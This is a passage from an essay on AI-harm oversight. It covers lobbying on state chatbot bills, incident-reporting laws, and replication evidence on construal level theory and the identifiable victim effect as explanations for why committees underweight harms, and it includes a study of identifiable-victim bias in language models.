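Companies rarely have trouble getting their own information to legislators. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compares chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added limits on companies' liability. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.

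Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither the company nor the sponsoring legislators answered Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill but said Google was consistent about what it wants in each provision. His group had its own objection to the bills' rules on when a user counts as a child, arguing that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data about their behavior.

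The similar wording suggests a common origin but does not prove that Google wrote it. A company may properly explain how a clause would affect its product, and legislators need to know this. But a family whose child was harmed would have to follow bills in six states to do the same. Restricting lawsuits also limits what comes to light, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that a legislature may never see.

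### Duties to report AI incidents

Several laws now require companies to report certain harms, or will soon.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | For high-risk systems: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authorities | Original start August 2, 2026. An amending package proposed in November 2025 puts back the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as welfare and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
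| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | For frontier models: catastrophic harm, and injuries or deaths from stolen model weights or loss of control, among others | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
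| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | State regulator | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Yearly | State Office of Suicide Prevention | In force; first reports due July 2027 |

These laws make somebody responsible for reporting individual cases to an authority, even when no newspaper has found them. They do much less about information lost before it reaches the company. The company's deadline generally starts when it learns of an incident, and the reviewer who read the epileptic man's conversation never learned that he had a seizure.

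Thresholds exclude many other cases. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that injures 800 people in 800 separate conversations would not meet that test. Article 73 would not normally apply either, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Article 55 might cover the man's seizure, if the company found out about it. SB 243 will produce a count of referrals, but like OpenAI's figure for suicidal users, it will not show how many people were harmed.

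Article 73 would probably not have covered Robodebt either. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt simply divided a person's annual income by 26. The Dutch model would probably qualify as high-risk, but the tax authority would have had to report itself for breaching the rights of people it believed were cheating.

Legislators do not usually see the reports. California's emergency office can keep individual reports confidential, and from 2027 it will send the legislature a yearly summary without names. A summary is better than nothing, but it can leave out information, as the Australian cabinet's did.

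### What to ask for

To find out what went wrong in a particular body, a briefer can compare the papers its members received with what they did and with their own estimates, collected before they see the reference value. If that value is 800 injuries, the results might look like this:

| Figure in the members' papers | Members' estimate | Action | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 30 | Little | Missing information |
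| 800 | About 30 | Little | Misjudgment of the harm's size |
| 800 | About 800 | Little | Weak incentives, too little weight on the harm, or a defensible priority |

In the last case, the briefer can ask members anonymously what they would give up to prevent the injuries. If they would give up much more than their public votes suggest, incentives are the likelier cause. If their answers match their votes, the members should explain their priorities, because they may have good reasons.

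Some documents are especially useful:

- **The earliest written warning, with every later version of the summary.** In Australia, anyone who laid the February memo beside the March proposal could have seen that averaging had disappeared.
- **Twenty confirmed injuries from hospital or court records.** If 18 of them never reached the regulator, the reporting system is losing most cases.
- **The complaints behind one line of a summary.** Reading them shows whether "health information" means a wrong clinic address or a seizure.
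- **Whatever an outside reviewer saw before clearing the system.** The Ombudsman's 2017 report was only as good as what the departments had told him.

If an official says "we never saw that memo" and the distribution list confirms that she wasn't sent it, the problem was missing information. If she calls the injuries isolated cases when her file records 800 of them, she has probably misjudged them. If she says that stopping the system would cause a budget shortfall, the financial incentive is at least part of the reason she didn't act. Officials have good reason to plead ignorance after a scandal, so dated documents deserve more trust than recollections.

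If members lack information, the briefer should give them the count and ask for their estimates again. A member whose estimate then rises from 30 to 800 only needed the number. If another member reads and accepts the same evidence but still answers 100, a psychological explanation is worth testing.

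## Checking whether abstract thinking is the cause

A committee member who accepts the evidence of 800 injuries but still puts the number at 100 may be picturing the harm too vaguely, which is how construal level theory would explain her error. According to the theory, people picture a distant event through a few features that seem essential, and a near event through its details. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) calls the sparse picture a high-level construal and the detailed one a low-level construal.

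A feature belongs in the high-level picture if changing it would greatly change what the event means. The case of the man with epilepsy would have been a different event if the chatbot had given him good advice, but much the same if he had typed his question on a laptop instead of a phone. So we would expect a legislator thinking about seizures two years away to keep "dangerous medical advice from a chatbot" in mind but not the phone, the sister or the sixth day.

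The theory applies even when people have the same information about near and distant events. Trope and Liberman suspect that people get used to thinking about the distant future in general terms because they usually know few details about it, and that they keep doing so out of habit when they do have the details. Their *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) treats all four kinds of psychological distance as distance from oneself in the here and now.

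Details tend to make people doubt their forecasts, so Trope and Liberman also expect people to be at least as confident about the distant future as about the near future, even though they know less about the distant future. A committee that thought this way might give too narrow a range for a future harm, whether or not its best estimate was too low.

### Measuring abstraction with everyday activities

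Researchers most often measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists 25 activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are:

- putting a key in the lock
- securing the house

A questionnaire can measure how abstractly people think by asking them to choose between a description of how an action is done and a description of why. For locking a door, the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". For voting, they are "marking a ballot" and "influencing the election". A person's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose. To test whether distance makes people think more abstractly, an experimenter asks some people to imagine doing these things tomorrow and others to imagine doing them next year. If it does, the "next year" group should score higher.

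Even a large difference would not show that distance makes people underweight harms. Abstract thinking would also have to lower the weight they give a harm. In the simplest model, the two effects multiply:

effect of distance on judgment, through abstraction = effect of distance on abstraction × effect of abstraction on judgment

Suppose distance raises abstraction by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction lowers the weight people give a harm by 0.4 standard deviations. Distance then lowers that weight by 0.2 standard deviations through abstraction. If either effect is zero, distance doesn't change the weight through abstraction. If abstraction makes harms seem worse, distance leads to overweighting through abstraction.

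### Whether abstraction makes a harm seem smaller

The theory does not settle whether abstract thinking makes an act seem worse or less bad. Trope and Liberman argue that distance strengthens people's reaction to the abstract description of an event and weakens their reaction to its details. "Cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", so they expect cheating to seem worse when it is further away.

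In the chatbot case, abstract thinking could make a legislator take the distant harm more or less seriously, depending on the abstract description she uses. If she thought "a chatbot endangers patients" instead of "a chatbot answered a question about pills", she would take it more seriously, because the abstract description sounds worse. If she thought "health information" instead of picturing a man having a seizure on the floor, she would take it less seriously.

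Early experiments suggested that distance makes wrongdoing seem worse. In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) found that people condemned offensive acts more severely when they imagined the acts further in the future or from another person's perspective. *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009) reports that people also judged others' questionable behavior more harshly when it was set in the distant future.

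In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) changed how abstractly people were thinking without changing distance. They asked some students why they would look after their health, then repeatedly asked the reason for each answer. They asked others how they would do it, in increasingly practical detail. The students then judged four acts, including a man eating his dead dog and a student cheating on an exam. On a scale where 5 was the harshest rating, the "why" group averaged 2.5 and the "how" group 3.7. Abstract thinking also made judgments less harsh in another experiment, which used two stories that were more realistic, including one about a student who abandoned a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning.

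Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated both kinds of experiment with students in Belgrade. Distance in time made no reliable difference in their own data or when they added the data from the Israeli and American laboratories. Thinking about "why" again made people more lenient. But students who judged the acts from the viewpoint of someone they knew were harsher than those who consulted their own feelings (3.9 versus 3.5 on a five-point scale).

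The theory's two steps can't explain all of this. If social distance made people think abstractly, and abstract thinking made them lenient, socially distant judgments should have been more lenient too. Perhaps the students assumed their acquaintances were stricter than themselves.

In their reply, *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances* (2014), Eyal, Liberman and Trope offer a different explanation of the lenient judgments. People who have just answered a series of "why" questions may then ask why the wrongdoer acted that way, and find excuses. Eyal, Liberman and Trope also acknowledge that distance in time has had no consistent effect, and Gong and Medin call the results for time puzzling in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*.

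These studies are a weak guide to how legislators judge injuries. Several of the acts, such as cleaning a house with an old national flag, have no victim. Judging how wrong an act is also isn't the same as deciding how much weight to give 800 seizures.

### The 2026 multilab test

The evidence that distance leads to abstraction once looked much stronger. A 2015 meta-analysis of the published experiments found a medium-sized effect, but most of those experiments were small. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, April 2026) reports a far larger test, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

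Each laboratory assigned its participants at random to one of four experiments, and then to the near or the distant version. The experiments on time and space repeated well-known original studies that had 32 and 68 participants. The researchers found no suitable studies to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the same design. All participants then chose between descriptions on the Behavior Identification Form.

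| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original effect | New effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home outside a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of moving and needing help | A 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
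| Social | Someone of similar age and interests does the activities | Someone very different does them | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number supports the theory. If scores are bell-shaped, the original effect for time means that a random person from the "next year" group would have about a 74% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the "tomorrow" group. With the new effect, the chance is about 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. On average, the "next year" group chose only a third of one more abstract description, out of 19, than the "tomorrow" group. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and five showed one in the opposite direction.

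The result for social distance runs against the theory, but seems to come from a flaw in the questionnaire. Most of the abstract descriptions sound nicer than the concrete ones, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect shrank to 0.006, so the result is not evidence for or against the theory.

The small size of the earlier experiments helps explain how the literature could have been so wrong. A typical one had 70 participants. With two groups of 35, a difference has to reach about 0.48 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.08, every significant result in the predicted direction from a study that size exaggerates it at least about sixfold. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore publish many exaggerated ones. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 would take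 about 4,900 people, and none of the earlier experiments was that large.

Two other checks support this explanation. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (SIPS, 2025), a conference presentation, reports replications of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with samples 2.5 times the original size and 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, which is about 0.2 on the table's scale.

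Calderon and colleagues also describe Maier and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2015 meta-analysis. After correcting for publication bias, the reanalysis estimated the effect of distance on abstraction to be near zero. It also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. The near-zero estimate doesn't prove that there is no effect, because the statistical method pulls estimates toward zero, as Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* explains. The multilab test doesn't have this problem, because it used new data and reported every result.

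### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory responded in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026), arguing that the project fell short of established standards in several ways. Some of their points are stronger than others.

One objection is that many participants were inattentive. About 17% of participants could not later pick out the distance they had imagined, and over 21% could not in the experiment on time. Leaving those people out hardly changes the results. The effect for time stays at 0.08, although its interval now just includes zero. Still, a person can remember the words "next year" without having thought much about them while answering.

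An earlier experiment suggests that this could matter. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) had students select the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their lives then. Among the 485 students analyzed, those thinking a year ahead chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those thinking a day ahead, an effect size of 0.28. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance. This is the best evidence for the defenders' side, though the effect is less than a third of the original. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished study of 897 people in which the effect was −0.18. They think the 2015 meta-analysis, which Ledgerwood co-wrote, probably exaggerated the effect.

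Another objection in the commentary is that some participants were not native speakers and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. The laboratories had independent translators translate each version back into the original language to catch errors, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects varied by country or language. Bad translation is therefore unlikely to explain all four results. These checks don't fully address the objection about native speakers, because a laboratory working in English may have tested many students who spoke it as a second language.

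Defenders also complain that the near and distant versions were confusing or too weak, and that the project's checks could not reveal this. The project asked each participant to rate a distance from an experiment they had not taken part in. People rated next year as much further away than tomorrow, which shows that they know it is further away but not that they felt the distance while thinking about brushing their teeth, so the complaint has some merit. However, the effect on abstraction was no larger in laboratories where people rated the distances as further apart.

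The defenders are right that the pleasantness of the descriptions distorted some results, as Calderon and colleagues had also found. Correcting for this raises the effect for time to 0.12, which helps the theory a little, but it doesn't help the theory for space or likelihood.

A limitation that matters more to a briefer is that the questionnaire covers only one kind of abstract thinking, which is thinking about why something is done rather than how. It does register abstract thinking, since scores rose by 1.42 standard deviations when researchers told people directly to think abstractly. But a briefing note that files a seizure under "health information" is abstract in another way, because it uses a broad category. The multilab test did not measure whether distance makes people think in broader categories.

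The commentary reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new experiment, and both show an effect of distance in time. A small effect of that kind may well be real, but it would explain little of the committee member's error. If distance raises abstraction by 0.28 standard deviations, the figure from Sánchez and colleagues, and each standard deviation of abstraction lowers people's estimates by half a standard deviation, which is a generous assumption, then distance lowers the estimates by 0.14 standard deviations. If members' estimates of the injuries have a standard deviation of 200, that is 28 injuries, whereas the member who answered 100 was 700 too low.

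### Distance without abstraction

Distance could still lower the weight people give a harm in some way other than through abstraction. Many published experiments found that distance changes people's predictions and choices, and Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could account for that. They suggest looking for explanations that don't rely on the theory, or for faults in the experiments.

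Time discounting, a much older idea than construal level theory, could also explain why people underweight distant harms. As Trope and Liberman recount, people often prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later, and a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A legislator might discount injuries two years away in the same way, even if she pictured them vividly. But people discount losses less steeply than gains, and dread can make a delayed loss feel worse. Most of this research also concerns what people want for themselves, so it is a loose guide to how they treat harm to strangers.

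Distance may also weaken feelings. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* reports two meta-analyses of experiments on emotion. Taking a distant perspective weakened people's emotions by about half a standard deviation. Thinking abstractly weakened only basic emotions, and by just 0.2 standard deviations. So if distance does make people underweight harms, weaker feelings are a more likely cause than abstraction, although selective publication could have inflated these numbers too. Weaker feelings don't always make judgments worse. Committee B, which ended at 400 when the reference value was 40, would have done better if its members had felt less strongly.

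### Bringing climate change closer to home

Many climate researchers thought that people did too little about climate change because its effects seemed uncertain and seemed to fall on other places, other people and later generations. They tried to reduce this distance by presenting climate change as something happening here and now. This approach directly tests whether reducing distance helps, because it should work regardless of whether distance acts through abstraction, feeling or anything else.

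*Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025), a study of hikers affected by wildfires, reviews this research and finds little evidence that reducing distance works on its own. Many of the findings that seem to support the idea are correlations. People who feel that climate change is close may do more about it, but they may feel that way because they already cared and so paid attention to local floods. If so, making an indifferent person feel closer to the problem might not change what they do.

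Another possibility is that many people did not feel far from climate change to begin with, so there was little distance to remove. The same could be true of AI, since large majorities in the surveys of local US officials already expected more surveillance and misinformation. A briefer who wants to make a harm feel closer should first ask members how remote it seems to them.

Even a clear success would not show better calibration, because this research mostly asks whether people act.

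### What a briefer can still assume

Summaries remove many details, so it is reasonable to assume that members lack them and to supply them. Even if construal level theory were entirely wrong, a legislator would still need details to judge how severe a harm is and which rule might prevent it.

Members may not picture a remote harm abstractly, and a more vivid picture may not bring their estimates closer to the reference value. If a member's estimate is too low, her distance from the victims does not explain why. She may have misread the rate or doubted the source, and the quickest way to find out is to ask her how she reached her figure.

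Describing a harm in local terms can even backfire. If the 800 injuries were spread evenly across the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, each district would have about two. A briefer who gave only the local figure to make the harm feel close could make it look trivial, so the briefing should include the national figure too.

One committee is too small for a briefer to find out by experiment whether abstract thinking is the cause. Suppose half the members read that the injuries will happen next month, half read that they will happen in two years, and all of them estimate how many there will be. Detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations would take about 400 members. With twelve, the result would depend mostly on who happened to be in which half.

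## Checking whether unnamed victims count for less

In 1968, Thomas Schelling asked what a government should pay to make deaths slightly less likely. He contrasted a six-year-old girl who needs an operation with the extra deaths caused by worse hospitals. A particular person's death, he wrote, invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", but most of this disappears when the death is statistical. He therefore suggested asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk instead of what a life is worth.

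Suppose each of a million chatbot users would pay $20 for a fix that cuts their risk of death by two in a million. Together they would pay $20 million to save two lives on average, or $10 million a life. According to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (2014), Schelling named this figure the "value of statistical life", and cost-benefit analysts now use it routinely. Schelling hoped it would avoid the moral argument about pricing lives, but Banzhaf thinks it made the argument worse.

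The calculation gives every user the same weight, whether or not anyone knows their name. Schelling's remark about anxiety and awe is about how people react when they don't calculate. Psychologists later called this pattern the identifiable victim effect. If the effect is strong, it could explain why a legislator who accepts that a chatbot causes 800 injuries a year would give up almost nothing to prevent them.

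### What "identified" can mean

In the weakest sense, an identified victim is one whom someone has already picked out. The person who filed complaint number 88 is identified in this sense even if the regulator never opens the file, but next year's victims are not, because nobody yet knows who they will be. More often, researchers mean that donors learn a victim's name, age or story, or see a photograph. Many experiments also compare one victim with a group, which is a separate difference, because donors can learn the names and see the faces of all eight children in a group of eight.

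A lone victim is also the whole of her own group, so helping her seems to solve the entire problem. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes earlier research by Karen Jenni and Loewenstein into four possible causes of the effect. Three were that identified victims are more vivid, that they are certain to suffer rather than merely at risk, and that people judge their cases after the event, when it is easier to assign blame. Jenni and Loewenstein found only weak support for these, but strong support for the fourth, the proportion of the group that is harmed. A disease that kills 100 people out of 100 seems a calamity, but one that kills 100 people scattered across a country is much less disturbing.

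Names also complicate experiments, because donors may react to details they reveal, such as sex and nationality. Small and Loewenstein therefore tested the weakest sense of identification on its own. They gave students $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards that made half of them lose the money. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with a student who had lost theirs, chosen by drawing a number from a bag. Some drew the number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Students learned nothing about the recipient from the number, but those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it after.

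They also paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Every letter described the same four needy families. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and $2.33 when it had yet to choose. Neither group of donors learned which family would get it.

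Both results are fragile. In the first study, Small and Loewenstein assigned students to the two versions in groups of about ten, so there were only roughly eight sessions, and one unusually generous group could have moved the average. The second result only just reached statistical significance. Small and Loewenstein also found no sign of the emotion that Schelling described. When they showed the charity's letter to 42 other students, those who read about the chosen family reported no more sympathy than those who read about the family still to be chosen.

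### Rokia and the food shortages

The best-known experiments used a much stronger contrast. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), people on a university campus in Pennsylvania received five one-dollar bills for completing a survey about technology. Each person then read a letter from Save the Children and could donate some of the money. One letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and a promise that any donation would go to her. The other had statistics, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Donations averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics.

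Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave Rokia $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson almost entirely removed the gap by reducing gifts to Rokia, without increasing gifts to the statistical victims. In a second experiment, the result was the same whether the lesson described people as giving more to identified victims or less to statistical ones.

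A third experiment, with 159 people, tested a letter containing both Rokia's story and the statistics. It raised an average of $1.43 per person, compared with $2.38 for the story alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. So adding the statistics removed most of the extra donations that the story had brought in.

The statistics may have reduced gifts to Rokia by reminding donors that millions were affected by the famine, which made $5 seem useless. Small and colleagues prefer the explanation that calculation weakens sympathy. In a fourth experiment, they had some people do arithmetic before reading the letter and others describe their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who had described feelings, although her letter contained no statistics. Gifts to the statistical victims did not differ between the two groups.

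Small and colleagues' results don't show that a briefer should leave the statistics out. As they point out, there is no correct amount to give a hungry child, so we can't tell from the results whether people gave Rokia too much or the others too little. An oversight body with a reference value can tell whether it is overrating or underrating a harm. If it overrates one, as Committee B did, the dampening effect of statistics is useful.

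### What happened when others repeated the experiments

A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and the help they received. Donations in the Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 the experiment found. For single victims, the correlation was 0.10, or about 40 cents. The largest study, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of only 0.004.

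The meta-analysts found little sign that journals had favored positive results. Maier and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found moderate evidence of this bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002, which amounts to a difference of less than a cent. Their method, like the one applied to the construal experiments, pulls estimates toward zero, so new data make a better test.

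Maier and colleagues also collected new data in an attempt to repeat the Rokia study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an interval reaching 0.3%. Even an effect at that upper limit would change donations by only about 20 cents.

Another well-known experiment also failed to replicate. In 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. Names, ages and photographs raised the students' offers only when there was one child. Other researchers repeated the study with 2,003 Americans and analyzed data from 1,835 of them. Neither naming the children nor changing their number made a difference.

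The only clear difference was that people offered less to children with Russian names, whom the researchers described as Russian, than to children with American names or no names. A name could therefore make victims abroad count for less to a legislator hearing about their injuries.

Defenders of the effect have several replies. Participants in both replications only imagined donating, so being generous cost them nothing. The repeat of Kogut and Ritov's study also capped offers at $5, while the original set no upper limit. Offers in the repeat averaged about $3, and 36% of people in one group offered the maximum, which left little room for a name to raise them. Americans doing paid online tasks may also differ from Israeli students or people on a campus in Pennsylvania.

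Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) answered the first reply in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, a registered report that used real money. Each participant chose between keeping 60 pence while a poor child received 10, and taking 50 pence while the child received 50. In one experiment, the researchers had either already chosen the child or would choose one afterward. In another, some participants saw the child's photograph, name, age and nationality. Neither kind of identification made people significantly more generous. But the generous option cost only 10 pence, and more than nine in ten people in the first experiment chose it, so this test also had little room to detect an increase.

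The five experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) at least partly avoided that problem. In the first, people imagined a kindergarten asking for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children, and they could name any sum. Showing a picture of one of the children did not raise the amount they gave, nor did adding a story about four-year-old Laura, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. In another experiment, on childhood cancer, a personal letter from parents raised less than a description of the hospital's work.

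| Comparison | People compared | Money | Not identified | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues: statistics or Rokia | About 60 | Real, up to $5 | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Repeat of Kogut and Ritov: children without or with names and photographs | About 900 | Imagined, up to $5 | About $3 | About $3 |
| Vu and colleagues: child not yet chosen or already chosen | About 600 | Real, 10 pence | 92% generous | 93% generous |
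| Moche and colleagues: no picture or a picture | 984 | Imagined, any sum | $72.64 | $64.20 |

The small sample in the first row helps explain why the original result was so large. With about 30 people in each group, a difference had to exceed roughly $1 to be statistically significant. A true effect of 20 or 40 cents could therefore have reached significance only if the measured difference was larger than the true one, as in the early construal experiments.

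The remaining reply concerns online samples. In *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, Lake (2026) reports on a working paper led by René Bekkers of VU Amsterdam that checked which findings about giving replicate. The identifiable victim effect failed to replicate in both field experiments and a registered report. The registered report may be the one by Vu and colleagues, but the field experiments are separate evidence and tested appeals outside online surveys.

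Researchers could still find the effect among certain donors or with certain photographs. But a briefer could do little with that finding without knowing whether a particular committee's members resemble those donors.

Identifying a victim also doesn't always affect feelings and donations together. In the Rokia experiment, people gave more to the identified child but did not report significantly stronger feelings. Moche and colleagues found that identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but didn't raise their donations. So a committee might find a named man's case more upsetting than 212 anonymous complaints and still give both the same weight.

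### One child or eight

People often cite the identifiable victim effect together with two claims about the number of victims. Scope insensitivity means that the value people place on preventing a harm grows much more slowly than the number of victims. For example, someone might pay $10 to prevent one injury but only $12 to prevent eight. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that people care less in total as the number of victims grows, so the same person might pay only $8 to prevent eight injuries. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, this decline begins with the second victim.

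In the repeat of Kogut and Ritov's study, people were as distressed by eight sick children as by one and offered about as much, which contradicts compassion fade. But Moche and colleagues list compassion fade among the significant results of an experiment that compared 20 children with 200. Compassion fade may appear in some settings, but the evidence is too mixed for a briefer to assume that a larger number will make a committee care less.

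The same replication is fairly good evidence of scope insensitivity. The drug cost $500,000 whether it was for one child or eight, so a dollar did eight times as much good with eight. Yet people offered about $3 in both cases. Their elasticity to impact, the percentage by which a valuation rises when the impact rises by one per cent, was roughly zero.

A more charitable reading is that a person with $5 to spend may give what she thinks is her fair share, whatever the cause, without meaning to put a value on a child's life. If so, her $3 donation is weak evidence of how she values eight children compared with one.

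A technique called unit asking partly avoids this problem. Moche and colleagues asked some people what they would give to one poor child before asking what they would give to all 20. Those people offered $89.92 for the 20 children, while people who answered only the second question offered $47.09. The extra question would have made no difference if people had calculated the total from a settled value for each child. Many people seem not to have thought about the number of children until prompted, which would be a problem for any body that reads totals in a summary. Lake reports that unit asking is among the techniques that have been replicated.

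Unit asking raised donations, but it doesn't show what the right amount is, and a body that already overweights a harm doesn't need a larger response. A briefer can apply the idea more neutrally by asking a member what she would spend to prevent 80 injuries and what she would spend to prevent 800. If she names the same sum, she should explain why. A safeguard might cost the same in both cases, but she should normally be willing to pay more to prevent more injuries.

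### From donors to officials

Even if the original experiments had held up, they would be weak evidence about oversight bodies. A donor decides how much of her own money to keep, so giving more to Rokia leaves less for herself. A regulator dividing an inspection budget has to spend other people's money on somebody, so giving more to one group of victims leaves less for another. This could make the effect smaller, since people who see one victim and a group side by side usually prefer to help the group, as Moche and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. But a legislator voting on a single bill may have no such comparison to make.

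The Rokia experiments also measured how much people donated, without asking them to estimate how many children were hungry. A person could know the exact figure and still give nothing. So the experiments can't explain why a committee member who has read that there were 800 injuries puts the number at 100. At most, they could explain why she might accept the figure and still do little about the injuries.

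Officials usually have to justify their decisions, and some must use cost-benefit rules that value every life equally, but they may still react to victims much as donors do. Researchers have mostly tested the public, although one experiment on personal stories involved Chilean politicians.

If officials do show this effect, it might influence what they fund more than how seriously they take AI harms in general. The 800 users injured last year are already particular people, but it isn't yet settled who will be injured next year. A body that favored victims who are already settled would lean toward compensating last year's users over protecting next year's, though it could also have good legal reasons to pay compensation.

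Vu and colleagues also found a much larger effect that may matter more to an oversight body. In another version of their experiment, participants knew what they would earn from each option but not what the child would get. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but more than half didn't, whether or not the researchers had already chosen the child. Among people whose interests conflicted with those of an unchosen child, the share making the generous choice fell from 92% to under 60%.

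Similarly, a regulator who never asks a company how many users its chatbot injured can spend her budget on something else without having to think of herself as callous. Sending her the count without waiting for her to ask might solve this, but giving her one victim's name would not.

A regulator with thousands of complaints could have a language model sort them by urgency before a person reads them. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 language models for the identifiable victim effect in 51,955 trials, in which the models divided small imaginary budgets after reading about victims. On average, the models favored the identified victim by 0.22 standard deviations, but results varied widely. Some models trained to follow instructions favored the identified victim by as much as 1.56 standard deviations, while models specialized in reasoning tended to favor the statistical victims,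 by up to 0.85. Asking models to think step by step increased the average effect from 0.15 to 0.41.

Raiyan mixes up two scales in describing the models' average as about twice the human one. The human figure for single victims is a correlation of 0.10, which is about 0.20 standard deviations, so the models' average is close to what the older human experiments found and well above what the newer ones found. One possible reason is that the models learned from text full of charity appeals.

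Raiyan ran the tests in March and April 2026, so newer models may behave differently. A regulator can check her own system by submitting the same complaint with and without the victim's name and comparing the rankings. She could test several hundred complaints this way in an afternoon, which would give a much clearer answer than an experiment on a committee of twelve.

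## Checking how feelings and experience distort rare harms

A member who accepts the figures may still give a harm too little weight, and construal level theory and the identifiable victim effect do little to explain why. Her feelings might explain it, or the way she learned about the risk, since people treat a rare event differently when they read its probability than when they judge it from cases they have followed. Feelings and experience could also lead a body to give a rare harm far too much weight.

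### What feelings respond to

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge how bad and how likely a risky outcome is, but also feel emotions such as dread or worry, which can arise before they have judged anything. These feelings usually agree with the judgment, but when the two conflict, the feelings often determine what people do. For example, many people fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but worry little about car accidents, which are more likely. Older theories of choice already included emotions that people expect to feel later, such as regret, while the risk-as-feelings hypothesis is about what people feel as they decide.

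Vivid descriptions strengthen these feelings. Reading that a truck rolled onto a man's car and crushed his skull is more upsetting than reading that he died in an accident. In one experiment, people offered more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause, even though that also includes terrorism. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell even at subsidized prices, perhaps because few buyers have a clear picture of a flood.

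Fear also grows as a danger approaches, even if its likelihood stays the same. People's hearts beat more slowly when an electric shock was 12 minutes away than when it was three or six. Ned Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when it was time to tell it. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds.

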